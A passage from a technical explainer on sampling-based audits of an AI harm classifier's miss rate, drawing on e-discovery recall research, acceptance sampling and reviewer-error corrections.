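The conversion formula and the method based on confirmed catches can give very different answers for the same audit. Suppose the operator believes the base rate is 0.1%, which means 1,000 harmful outputs in the million. After 3,000 clean reviews, as many as 998 harmful outputs could have passed. The formula therefore gives an upper bound of 99.8% on the miss rate, so the audit seems to have shown nothing. The method based on confirmed catches gives an upper bound of 53%.

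The 99.8% figure doesn't account for the 900 flagged outputs that experts confirmed were harmful. If the classifier had missed 998 of 1,000 harmful outputs, it could have caught only two. The formula fixes the total at 1,000 regardless of the number of misses. The other method adds the misses to the confirmed catches, so 998 misses and 900 catches make 1,898 harmful outputs and a miss rate of 53%.

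An operator who was sure of the 0.1% base rate wouldn't need the audit. If 1,000 outputs were harmful and the classifier caught 900, it missed 100, so the miss rate is 10%. The next table compares the two calculations for three assumed base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful outputs in total | Highest miss rate by the formula, after 3,000 clean reviews | Miss rate if 900 were caught |
|---|---|---|---|
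| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.8% | 10% |
| 0.19% | 1,900 | 53% | 53% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% | 91% |

The bottom row is the most dangerous because overestimating the amount of harm makes the classifier look better. An operator who assumed a base rate of 1%, perhaps because another product had one, could report a miss rate of at most 10%. But if there were 10,000 harmful outputs, the classifier would have missed 9,100 of them, and reviewers would have expected to find about 27 in a sample of 3,000. They found none, so the assumption is almost certainly wrong. The 10% figure comes from counting thousands of harmful outputs as caught when no one had ever seen them.

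An assumed base rate is still useful for planning an audit before anyone has reviewed the flags, and a cautious planner would use the lowest plausible value. Once experts have confirmed the flags, the result should rest on the number confirmed. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing "ei-Recall"* (2015) proposed a version of this approach for legal review, "elusion interval recall", which calculates recall from the interval around elusion. It was meant to replace a collection of methods that the article described as mostly invalid.

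The operator could also measure the base rate by having experts review a random sample of all outputs. e-Discovery Team's *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known* gives an example. If a sample shows that a collection has between 10,000 and 15,000 relevant documents, and the lawyers found 8,000, recall is between 53% and 80%. The article warns against dividing by the midpoint and reporting 64% as if it were exact.

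That works tolerably when relevant documents are common. In the article's main example, 384 documents in a sample of 1,534 are relevant. At a base rate of around 0.1%, a sample of the same size would contain one or two harmful outputs. Two would give a 95% interval of about 160 to 4,700 harmful outputs in the million. Dividing the 900 catches by 4,700 gives a recall of 19%, and dividing them by 160 gives about 560%, which is impossible, so the operator would learn only that recall is at least 19%. Reviewing all 2,000 flags takes only slightly more work than reviewing that sample and establishes the number of catches exactly.

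### When experts review only some of the flags

Some classifiers flag too many outputs for experts to review them all. The auditor then has to estimate the number of catches as well as the number of misses, and allow for error in both. The highest plausible miss rate combines the largest plausible number of misses with the smallest plausible number of catches.

Suppose experts in the invented example review a random 200 of the 2,000 flags and confirm 90 as harmful. The best estimate is still 900 catches. But if the auditor puts separate 95% bounds on the catches and the misses, each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can be nearly 10%. The simplest remedy is to split the 5% between them, allowing each a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The catches are then at least about 760. The numerator in the bound on misses rises from 3.00 to 3.69, so after 3,000 clean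 reviews there could be up to about 1,230 misses.

| Clean reviews of passed outputs | Highest miss rate, all 2,000 flags reviewed | Highest miss rate, 200 flags reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 53% | 62% |
| 30,000 | 10% | 14% |

To bring the 14% back down to 10%, the auditor could either review the other 1,800 flags or increase the number of clean reviews of passed outputs from 30,000 to about 43,600. Reviewing the flags takes far fewer reviews in this example because nearly half of them are harmful, so an operator who can review them all should probably do so before enlarging the sample of passed outputs.

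The auditor can split the 5% error unevenly. Allowing 1% for the catches and 4% for the misses lowers the bound after 30,000 clean reviews from about 14% to just under 13%. The auditor has to choose the split before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the best one would raise the total chance of error above 5%.

### Why a single recall figure misleads

Many reports give recall as a single figure without bounds. The reviewer scales up the number of misses found in the sample to estimate the total, then divides the catches by the catches plus the estimated misses. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, showed how far off such estimates can be on average.

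In his example, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%. Reviewers sample 100 documents from each group. Over many repetitions, the recall estimates would average 31%.

The error comes from dividing by a number that varies a lot from sample to sample. The table shows the possible results for the 100 leftover documents. For simplicity, it treats the 1,000 catches as known.

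| Relevant documents in the leftover sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 2,000 | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 3,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 4,000 | 20% |
| 5 or more | 18% | 5,000 or more | 17% or less |

Finding three would give the right estimate. Finding five lowers the estimate by 8 points, but finding one raises it by 25, and finding none raises it to a perfect score. The estimate is therefore biased upward on average. Webber found that this bias is worst when relevant documents are rare, samples are small and recall is low, which is when an auditor most needs to know that something is wrong.

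In the invented example, each harmful output found in 3,000 reviews represents about 333 misses. Finding none would give an estimated recall of 100%, finding one would give 73%, and finding two would give 57%. An audit of this size could never give the right estimate for a classifier with a true recall of 90%. It would usually give 100%, and it would give the same estimate for a few much worse classifiers.

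Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to draw a smaller sample, because that lowers the risk of finding a missed document. An operator who reported only the estimated recall could get a perfect score most easily by reviewing very few outputs. If the operator reports the upper bound on the miss rate instead, a smaller clean sample always gives a worse result.

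The usual margin of error is unreliable here. Webber tested nine ways to calculate an interval for recall when reviewers sample both the returned and the leftover documents. Legal search then used a normal approximation, which assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. Like the textbook interval for a single rate, this interval shrinks to zero width when the leftover sample contains no relevant documents, putting recall at exactly 100%. More generally, the share of its intervals that contained the true recall was often below the stated confidence level.

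Webber recommends a Bayesian method. It starts from a weak prior for each group, with both parameters set to 0.5, and updates it with the sample from that group. It then draws 40,000 pairs of plausible values for the catches and the misses, calculates the recall for each pair, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Of the nine methods, only this one was accurate in all the conditions he examined.

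Webber counted intervals as "accurate" if they contain the true recall 95% of the time on average over a range of plausible collections. The exact bounds in the invented example hold at least 95% of the time for every possible elusion. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 outputs, Webber's prior would give a one-sided 95% limit on the miss rate of about 42%, instead of 53% with the exact bound. An operator who wants a fair picture of many classifiers could reasonably prefer the average guarantee, but a regulator deciding about one classifier has more reason to ask for the exact bound.

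### Evidence from real document reviews

In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20%. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) cites that result and reports a newer test of whether elusion samples accurately reflect recall.

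The paper's data came from Irish litigation over the collapse of an insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten topics, using two review tools. Both tools learn from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next. Two of the paper's five authors, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, had developed one of the tools, CAL. The other came from a leading commercial provider that the paper doesn't name but ACEDS identifies as Relativity.

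O'Halloran and colleagues estimated recall for the provider's tool in two ways. First, they ran an elusion test on the unread documents and counted every earlier decision as correct. Second, they took a stratified sample by dividing the whole collection into groups and sampling each one, including documents that the barristers had already accepted or rejected. An independent reviewer judged the stratified sample without seeing the earlier decisions. Six topics have results from both methods. The last column shows the result when an independent reviewer judged the elusion sample again.

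| Topic | Recall by stratified sample | Recall by elusion test, original reviewers | Recall by elusion test, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the stratified sample did in five of the six topics. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should stop using elusion tests. They regard a recall of 75% or more as reasonably high, and the provider's tool didn't reach that level in any of the six topics when measured by the stratified sample.

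The paper's other figures support the main finding for topic 1. The barristers marked about 13,000 documents as relevant with the provider's tool and about 19,000 with CAL. If the 13,000 were 94% of all relevant documents, there would be only about 14,000 in total. Either the 94% is far too high or the barristers applied a much looser standard when they used CAL. The counts for topics 3, 5 and 9 lead to the same conclusion. The evidence for topic 7 is weaker because its counts are compatible with the elusion result of 67%.

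There are reasons to be cautious about the exact size of the gaps. Grossman and Cormack were testing their own tool against a competitor's, and their results table has no confidence intervals. The recall formula, as the paper describes it, adds up relevant documents from the samples, with no mention that each sample must be weighted in proportion to the size of its group. If the researchers skipped this weighting, the stratified figures are wrong by an unknown amount.

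The data also fit poorly with their explanation that the original reviewers were biased because they knew that the unread documents were supposed to be irrelevant. If that were the main cause, an independent reviewer should have found more relevant documents and recall should have fallen. Instead, recall rose in six of the ten topics, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The last column does show that these estimates are unstable. For topic 9, a second reading of the same documents changed recall from 91% to 40%.

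A better explanation for much of the gap is that reviewers also reject some relevant documents by mistake, and an elusion sample misses these because it covers only unread documents. ACEDS gives a hypothetical case in which lawyers accept 250,000 documents, reject 750,000 and leave four million unread. An elusion sample points to 80,000 relevant documents among the unread, which gives a recall of 76% if the lawyers made no mistakes. But samples of the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are relevant, as are 300,000 of the rejected ones. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

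A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave had a similar gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes how a team of 24 reviewers used Relativity's learning tool on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. The elusion sample contained nothing relevant, so the tool reported a recall of 100%. An expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put recall at 64%. Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, says the two figures don't contradict each other, because the 100% is accurate for the unread documents and the rest of the gap came from the human reviewers. But the 100% isn't established even for the unread documents, because a sample with nothing relevant in it can't show that they contain nothing relevant.

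Relativity's help page *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* says that the validation procedure doesn't check for human error and advises customers to run their own quality checks. It also recommends "Elusion with Recall", which samples the whole collection, over a version that samples only the unread documents. But the recommended version assumes that reviewers correctly judged the documents they had already read, so it would not have found the mistakes in the ACEDS example either.

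For a harm classifier, the rejected documents correspond to the 1,100 flags that experts dismissed as false alarms. Suppose 200 of those flagged outputs were really harmful. The classifier then caught 1,100 harmful outputs, the 900 confirmed ones plus these 200, and the upper bound on its miss rate after 3,000 clean reviews falls from 53% to 48%. But the experts let those 200 through, so the classifier and the experts together could have missed up to 57% of harmful outputs. An operator should therefore say whether a reported miss rate describes the classifier alone or the whole process. A second, blind review of some dismissed flags would show how much the two rates differ.

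Some American courts have started to require samples of this kind. ACEDS reports that the judges in the Uber litigation and in a dispute over insulin prices rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone. In the insulin case, Magistrate Judge Singh wrote in April 2025 that the proposed method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the defendant to also sample the documents its reviewers had already judged.

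## Sample sizes that a good classifier can pass

In the invented example, 30,000 reviews is the smallest sample that could support the claim that the miss rate is at most 10%, and it does so only if the reviewers find no misses. A classifier that comfortably meets the target will often fail this audit, because the sample will include a few of its misses.

### The chance of a clean audit

The chance of finding nothing in *n* reviews is about exp(−*ne*). For a classifier with a true miss rate of 5%, the calculation is:

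1. With 900 catches and a miss rate of 5%, there are about 47 misses, because 47 is 5% of 947.
2. Dividing 47 by the 998,000 passed outputs gives an elusion of about 0.0047%.
3. At that elusion, 30,000 reviews would contain 1.42 harmful outputs on average.
4. The chance of finding none is exp(−1.42), or 24%.

| True miss rate | Harmful outputs among the 998,000 | Expected in 30,000 reviews | Chance of a clean audit |
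|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 2.5% | 23 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 5% | 47 | 1.42 | 24% |
| 10% | 100 | 3.01 | 5% |

The classifier in the third row misses half as much harm as the target allows, yet it fails the audit three times out of four. To have an even chance of passing, a classifier can miss only about 23% as much harm as the target allows. That figure is ln 2 divided by 3, so it doesn't depend on the target or the base rate.

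An audit can pass a classifier that misses too much, which Kaur calls false certification, or fail one that is good enough. The rule of three limits the chance of the first error to 5% but doesn't limit the chance of the second. If passing still requires finding no harmful outputs, reviewing more outputs makes the second error more common. With 60,000 reviews, the classifier with a 5% miss rate would pass only 6% of the time.

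### Audits that allow some finds

Manufacturers developed acceptance sampling to deal with the same problem in batches of goods. The inspector chooses a sample size and how many defects to allow in the sample. *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* (Levine, 2014), a guide for the e-discovery group EDRM, explains the method with a set of 2,000 documents that a human reviewer has already labelled. The lawyers want to be 95% confident that the reviewer's error rate is below 10%, and checking 29 documents is enough if they find no errors. But a reviewer with an error rate of only 1%, which the lawyers would accept, would fail that check 25% of the time. Levine instead checks 61 documents and allows up to two errors. The risk of accepting a 10% error rate stays below 5%, and the risk of rejecting a 1% error rate falls to about 2%.

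The same method works for the invented example. Suppose the operator wants to certify a miss rate of at most 10%, with a 5% risk of error, and wants a classifier whose true miss rate is 5% to pass at least four times in five. The operator has to find the smallest number of finds to allow, and the sample size that goes with it:

1. Choose a number of finds to allow, for example ten.
2. Look up the expected number of finds at which ten or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. From the Poisson distribution, this is 16.96. (For zero finds, it is the familiar 3.00.)
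3. Divide by the elusion at the limit. A miss rate of 10% means an elusion of 0.01002%, so the sample size is 16.96 / 0.0001002, or about 169,300.
4. Calculate how many finds the better classifier would have in that sample. At an elusion of 0.00475%, the average is 8.03.
5. Calculate the chance of ten or fewer finds when the average is 8.03. It is 81%, so the design works.

An audit that allows nine finds would take 156,700 reviews, and the better classifier would pass it 78% of the time, just short of the goal. The audit must therefore allow at least ten finds. Allowing ten takes about 170,000 reviews, between five and six times as many as the clean audit.

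| Finds allowed | Reviews needed | Passes if true miss rate is 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,900 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 1 | 47,300 | 93% | 70% | 34% |
| 2 | 62,800 | 98% | 82% | 43% |
| 5 | 104,900 | over 99.9% | 96% | 62% |
| 10 | 169,300 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 81% |

In every row, a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 10% passes 5% of the time. The right row depends on how good the operator thinks the classifier is. If its true miss rate is probably around 1%, allowing two finds is enough. Levine's example also allows two, and its acceptable rate was likewise about a tenth of the unacceptable one. The sample here is a thousand times larger because the rates are a thousand times smaller.

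A normal approximation gives a rough check on the 170,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which is about testing AI systems, sets up nearly the same problem: the true failure rate is about half of the permitted one, and the tester limits both kinds of error. Writing *e*₁ for the elusion at the limit and *e*₀ for that of the better classifier, the standard formula is

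*n* = ((1.645 × √*e*₁ + 0.842 × √*e*₀) / (*e*₁ − *e*₀))²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for a 5% error and an 80% chance of passing. The result is about 178,000, which is close enough for an approximation that treats a count of about ten as a continuous quantity.

The small-batch correction also matters, because 170,000 reviews would cover 17% of the passed outputs. If the operator needs conclusions only about these 998,000 outputs, about 151,500 reviews are enough, with up to nine harmful outputs allowed among them. The classifier with a 5% miss rate would then pass 83% of the time.

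Choosing a sample size between two rows of the table wastes reviews. Suppose a cautious operator reviews 40,000 outputs but still can't allow any finds, because allowing one would require 47,300. The operator reviews 10,000 more outputs, and the chance that the 5% classifier passes falls from 24% to 15%. A clean result would support a somewhat lower miss rate, but the operator needed only 10%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe the same effect for samples of relevant documents. To show that recall is at least 80%, a sample of 22 relevant documents may include one that the search missed, and a sample of 30 may include two. They call the sizes from 23 to 29 a "lose-lose situation", since the lawyers read more documents and the search has to do better to pass.

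### Classifiers near the limit

Quality engineers plot the chance of passing against the true defect rate to see how well a sampling plan separates good batches from bad ones. ASTM, which publishes industrial standards, calls this plot an operating characteristic curve. For the audit with 169,300 reviews and ten finds, the curve falls gradually. A classifier passes 81% of the time if its miss rate is 5%, about half the time if it is 6.5%, and 23% of the time if it is 8%.

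*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, for any test with at most *n* independent observations, raising the failure rate from *p*₀ to *p* can lower the chance of passing by at most *n*(*p* − *p*₀). A test that reliably passes a good system must therefore often pass a slightly worse one. In the invented example, one additional miss among the 998,000 outputs could lower the chance of passing by at most 17 percentage points. The actual drop is about two points, so the bound holds but is of little use for this audit.

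The same paper gives a formula in which the difficulty of telling two close rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap takes about four times as many reviews. For a classifier with a miss rate of 7.5%, rather than 5%, to pass four times in five, the audit would need about 760,000 reviews by the normal approximation, before any small-batch correction. If an operator's classifier is that close to the limit, improving it or claiming a higher miss rate would probably be better than paying for such an audit.

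### Dimm's case against accept-on-zero

Legal reviewers have compared these options in terms of recall. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, starts from the direct method of measuring recall, which needs about 400 relevant documents, or about 400/π reviews at a base rate of π. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) similarly gives an average of 38,500 documents at a base rate of 1%. According to Levine, the two sides in the litigation over the diabetes drug Actos agreed to enlarge their sample until it contained at least 385 relevant documents.

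If the search had found 300 of the 400, its recall would be 75%, plus or minus five points, so the lawyers could be fairly sure that it was at least 70%. Dimm asks how many reviews an accept-on-zero test would need to rule out a recall below 70% with the same confidence. He allows a 2.5% error, which makes the numerator 3.69, and a miss rate of 30%, so the sample size is 3.69 / (0.3π), or about 12/π. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is about 12,000 reviews, compared with 400,000.

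The saving makes good searches more likely to fail. If the true recall is *R*, the search has (1 − *R*)/0.3 times as many misses as the test is meant to rule out, and its chance of passing is 0.025 raised to that power. A search with 80% recall has two thirds as many misses, so it passes 9% of the time, and one with 90% recall passes 29% of the time. The test is more likely to accept a search than to reject it only if recall is above about 94%.

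A search with 80% recall would pass the 300-out-of-400 test more than 97.5% of the time. Dimm also considers a test that requires the search to have found 80 of 100 sampled relevant documents. This test gives the same protection against recall below 70%, but a search with 80% recall passes it only about half the time. He regards accept-on-zero as the extreme version of this trade-off and calls it useless.

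That conclusion is too pessimistic for an exceptionally good classifier. The dedicated HarmBench classifier had a recall of 97.4% in Gao's test, and if it kept that recall in deployment, it would pass Dimm's accept-on-zero test 73% of the time. But the operator would need to be confident of the recall before running the test and have a plan for the 27% chance that the classifier fails.

### A test in several stages

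Dimm's alternative is a test that stops early when the answer is clear. The auditor first chooses a "splitting recall", above which the search should pass and below which it should fail. Reviewers then draw at random from the whole collection, flagged and passed alike, until they have 25 relevant items. If the search found nearly all of these or surprisingly few, the test ends. Otherwise the reviewers continue to 50, and so on. These are the limits for a splitting recall of 75%, in the terms of a harm classifier:

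| Harmful outputs in the sample | Fail if the classifier flagged at most | Pass if it flagged at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 24 |
| 50 | 32 | 43 |
| 100 | 69 | 82 |
| 200 | 145 | 156 |
| 400 | 300 | 301 |

Suppose the classifier flagged 21 of the first 25 harmful outputs. That is between 14 and 24, so the reviewers continue. If it has flagged 44 of the first 50, it passes and they can stop.

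Dimm chose the limits so that, across all five stages, a classifier with a recall below 70% passes at most 2.5% of the time, and one with a recall above 80% fails at most 2.5% of the time. A classifier with a recall of exactly 75% passes about half the time. The average number of reviews depends on the true recall, because classifiers far from the splitting recall usually finish the test early.

| True recall | Average harmful outputs needed | Average reviews at a base rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing | Chance of passing accept-on-zero |
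|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 168 | 168,000 | at most 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 272 | 272,000 | about 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 183 | 183,000 | at least 97.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 50 | 50,000 | at least 97.5% | 29% |
| 95% | 34 | 34,000 | at least 97.5% | 54% |

Dimm's method takes about a third fewer reviews than the direct method's 400,000 at 75% recall, and more than 90% fewer at 95% recall. He hopes this will encourage lawyers to aim for higher recall, since a better search also takes fewer reviews to test. For those who accept a 5% error instead of 2.5%, he gives a second set of limits that ends at 280 relevant documents instead of 400.

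An operator who has already reviewed every flag may not need to sample from the whole stream. When recall is high, most of the harmful outputs in Dimm's sample are ones the classifier flagged, which the operator has already counted. With a splitting recall of 90%, Dimm's test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a classifier with recall below 85%, and at most a 2.5% chance of failing one with recall above 95%. In the invented example, testing a classifier with 95% recall would take about 98,000 reviews on average and about 420,000 in an unlucky run. A single audit of 116,000 passed outputs that allows up to ten harmful ones gives the same protection, with a size known in advance. Dimm samples the whole collection partly so that any change in the reviewers' standards affects flagged and passed items alike.

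Dimm's test produces only a pass or a fail. He warns against estimating recall from the reviewed documents afterwards, because a test that ends in a pass is more likely to have ended on a lucky sample. The estimate would be too high after a pass and too low after a fail.

### Repeating or extending a failed audit

An operator whose audit finds a harmful output may be tempted to draw a new sample and try again. Each audit has a 5% chance of passing a classifier at the limit, so the chance that at least one of three independent audits passes it is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten audits, the chance is 40%. An audit that passes after several failures looks the same as one that passes on the first try, so anyone relying on it needs to know how many audits came before.

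Lewis and colleagues describe this as a common practice in legal review. The lawyers search until they think they have found most of the relevant documents, then sample the rest. If the sample contains a relevant document, they use it to train the software further, continue the search and test again. Although the search improves between tests, the process is still more likely to stop on a sample that happens to be too favourable. Lewis and colleagues conclude that every version of it is biased, including accept-on-zero. The same bias would arise if an operator retrained a classifier after each failed audit and reported the first clean audit.

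Repeatedly checking a single sample and stopping when the estimated recall reaches the target causes a similar bias. In a simple example from the same paper, every document in a collection is relevant and the lawyers want to find half of them. They draw ten documents at random before the search and stop when they have found five of the ten. The estimated recall is then 50%, but the true recall averages about 45%.

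One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error between the planned tries. With three tries, each is allowed a 1.67% chance of error, which requires about 40,900 reviews per try with no harmful outputs found. A classifier with a 5% miss rate would then pass at least one try 37% of the time. The same classifier would pass a single audit of 118,200 outputs that allows up to six harmful ones 67% of the time, and that audit takes slightly fewer reviews than all three tries together. Starting again discards the earlier results, including the harmless outputs.

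It is usually better to plan the extension and keep all the results. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Demonstrating Capability to Comply with an Acceptance Procedure* (2023) covers inspections in which each stage ends with either acceptance or more sampling, and only the last stage can end in rejection. A two-stage plan of this kind for the invented example could be:

1. Review 90,000 passed outputs. The classifier passes if at most two are harmful.
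2. Otherwise, continue to a total of 171,000. The classifier passes if at most ten of the 171,000 are harmful.

A classifier with a 10% miss rate would pass at one of the two stages 4.9% of the time, and one with a 5% miss rate would pass 81% of the time. The two stages together require only about 1,700 more reviews than the single-stage design. A classifier with a 1% miss rate would pass at the first stage 95% of the time, and passing there saves 81,000 reviews.

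An operator who can't fix the stages in advance can use time-uniform bounds, which are wider than ordinary bounds but remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying computer programs, notes that using them changes the constants in the sample size but not how quickly it grows as failures become rarer.

An operator who planned none of this can still report the result of the failed audit. Finding one miss in 30,000 reviews gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 158 misses, or a miss rate of 15%. This is above the 10% target, but the bound is still valid and may be good enough for some purposes.

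### Estimating a rate takes far more reviews

All of these audits test whether the miss rate is below a limit. Estimating the rate itself takes far more reviews when harm is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) calculates how many reviews this takes. The Act, a European law, requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall. To calculate recall, a platform has to estimate elusion among the posts it left up.

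Their table shows how many randomly chosen posts people must label to estimate a rate to within 20%, 10% or 5% of its true value, with 95% probability. For a rate of 0.1%, "within 20%" means an estimate between 0.08% and 0.12%.

| True rate | Labels for an estimate within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 | 24,508 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
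| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

The first column gives the number of reviews needed to estimate the elusion, *e*, to within 20% of its value at 95% confidence. When *e* is low, the relative margin of error is about 1.96/√*k*, where *k* is the number of harmful outputs found. Setting this margin to 0.2 gives *k* = 96, so the sample must be large enough to contain about 96 harmful outputs, which takes about 96/*e* reviews. An audit that finds no harmful outputs needs only about 3/*e* reviews to rule out an elusion of *e* or higher, a thirty-second as many.

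Estimating recall takes fewer labels when violations are common. Wei and colleagues ran a filter of ten keywords on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter caught 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it passed were toxic. Labeling about 2,250 randomly chosen passed comments would estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, which would put recall between 29% and 38%.

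In the invented example, suppose that 100 harmful outputs passed, so the miss rate is 10%. Estimating elusion to within 20% would then take about 960,000 reviews by the formula, or about 490,000 with the small-batch correction. The operator would then know that the miss rate is between about 8% and 12%. If 900 harmful outputs had passed, about 106,000 reviews would be enough to place the miss rate between 44% and 55%, so a poor classifier takes far fewer reviews to measure than a good one.

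The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a set of guidelines for lawyers, warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, any manageable sample may be too small to give a meaningful margin of error on recall, and that lawyers must then consider other kinds of evidence. Its default for checking a keyword search is to sample 6,000 of the documents the search left out. In the invented example, finding no harm in 6,000 passed outputs would only show that the miss rate is at most 36%, and a classifier that missed 10% of harm would have a 45% chance of failing to get even that result.

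## How reviewer errors change the bound

In the invented example, 30,000 clean reviews bound the miss rate at 10% only if the reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. But reviewers get tired, skim long answers and lack expertise in some subjects. When they overlook a harmful output, they record it as clean, which makes the classifier look better than it is.

### Correcting for overlooked harm

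A randomly drawn passed output leads to a finding only if it is harmful, which has probability *e*, and the reviewer recognises the harm, which has probability *s*. The chance of a finding in each review is therefore *s* × *e*, and this product takes the place of *e* in the rule of three:

1. The chance of a clean audit is (1 − *se*)ⁿ.
2. Setting this to 5% gives *se* ≈ 3/*n*.
3. Dividing by *s* gives the corrected bound, *e* ≈ 3/(*sn*).

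At a sensitivity of 0.8, 30,000 reviews are worth as much as 24,000 perfect ones. Keeping the original bound takes 30,000/0.8, or 37,500 reviews.

| Reviewer sensitivity (*s*) | Most harmful outputs missed, after 30,000 clean reviews | Highest miss rate with 900 catches | Clean reviews needed to keep the original bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 100 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 0.8 | about 125 | 12% | 37,500 |
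| 0.7 | about 142 | 14% | 42,900 |
| 0.5 | about 200 | 18% | 60,000 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to calculate how many records of AI agents taking a test someone must read to rule out a flaw in 5% or more of them. A perfect reader must read 59, a reader with a sensitivity of 0.8 must read about 75, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 must read 119. The approximation 3/(0.05*s*) gives 60, 75 and 120. The sensitivity of 0.8 was a cautious assumption about human readers, not a measurement.

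*s* has to be an average over the harmful outputs that passed. If half of them are obvious to reviewers and the other half are too technical for reviewers to recognise, *s* is 0.5 and the corrected bound still holds for the total. But an operator who measured *s* only on obvious harm would set it to 1 and apply no correction.

The miss rates in the table assume that the classifier caught exactly 900 harmful outputs. Reviewers who overlook a fifth of the harm among passed outputs may also overlook a fifth of it among flagged outputs. In that case the classifier caught 900/0.8, or 1,125, harmful outputs and missed at most 125, so its miss rate is still at most 10%. The correction cancels because it divides both the catches and the misses by 0.8.

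Even with this cancellation, the experts would have dismissed 225 harmful flags as false alarms, so the classifier and the experts together could have let through 350 of 1,250 harmful outputs, or 28%. The errors also no longer cancel if reviewers are worse at recognising harm among passed outputs than among flags.

### False alarms and second readers

Reviewers also sometimes call harmless outputs harmful. If they do this to 0.1% of harmless outputs, 30,000 reviews will produce about 30 false findings, and the audit has practically no chance of being clean even if the classifier missed nothing. Even at one mistake per 30,000 harmless outputs, a perfect classifier would fail the audit 63% of the time. To give it a 95% chance of passing, reviewers could make at most one such mistake in about 585,000 harmless outputs, which is unrealistic for people.

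A second reader therefore has to check each finding before it counts. The 30 extra readings add only 0.1% to the work. But these 30 outputs resemble harm the most, so the second reader will make mistakes on them more often than on ordinary outputs. If the second reader wrongly confirms 5% of them, 1.5 false findings will remain on average, and a perfect classifier will pass the audit only 22% of the time. Disputed findings may need a third reader or a discussion. Mohl and colleagues' graders settled ambiguous cases as a group.

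The second reader can also dismiss real harm. A harmful output counts as a finding only if both readers recognise it, so *s* is the product of their sensitivities. If the first reader recognises 80% of harmful outputs and the second confirms 90% of those, *s* is 0.72 and the audit needs about 41,700 clean reviews.

Checking the findings doesn't catch harm that the first reader missed, because nobody rereads the other 29,970 outputs. The operator could have a second person read all 30,000 and count an output as harmful if either reader reports it and a further check confirms it. Suppose each reader has a sensitivity of 0.8, the two make their mistakes independently, and the further check is always right. Together they recognise 96% of harmful outputs, so their 60,000 readings are equivalent to 28,800 perfect reviews. Reading 60,000 different outputs once each would be equivalent to 48,000.

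Reading new outputs is a better use of time than rereading old ones, as long as the operator knows *s* and hasn't run out of passed outputs. A second reading may also catch less than this calculation suggests. *Errors in visual search*, a series of experiments on why people overlook things, found that misses may be almost entirely random when the target is clearly visible. When targets were harder to see, people missed more of them systematically. If the same is true of reading, a second look would help most with obvious harm and least with subtle harm, which a classifier is also likely to pass.

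### The low-prevalence effect

The rarity of harm in an audit of passed outputs may itself lower *s*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. Twelve observers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each observer searched 2,000 images in the rarest condition and so saw only about 20 targets.

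In a second experiment, some kinds of target appeared more often than others. Observers missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. Audit reviewers could likewise miss more of an unusual kind of harm, even if the sample contained plenty of other harm to keep them alert.

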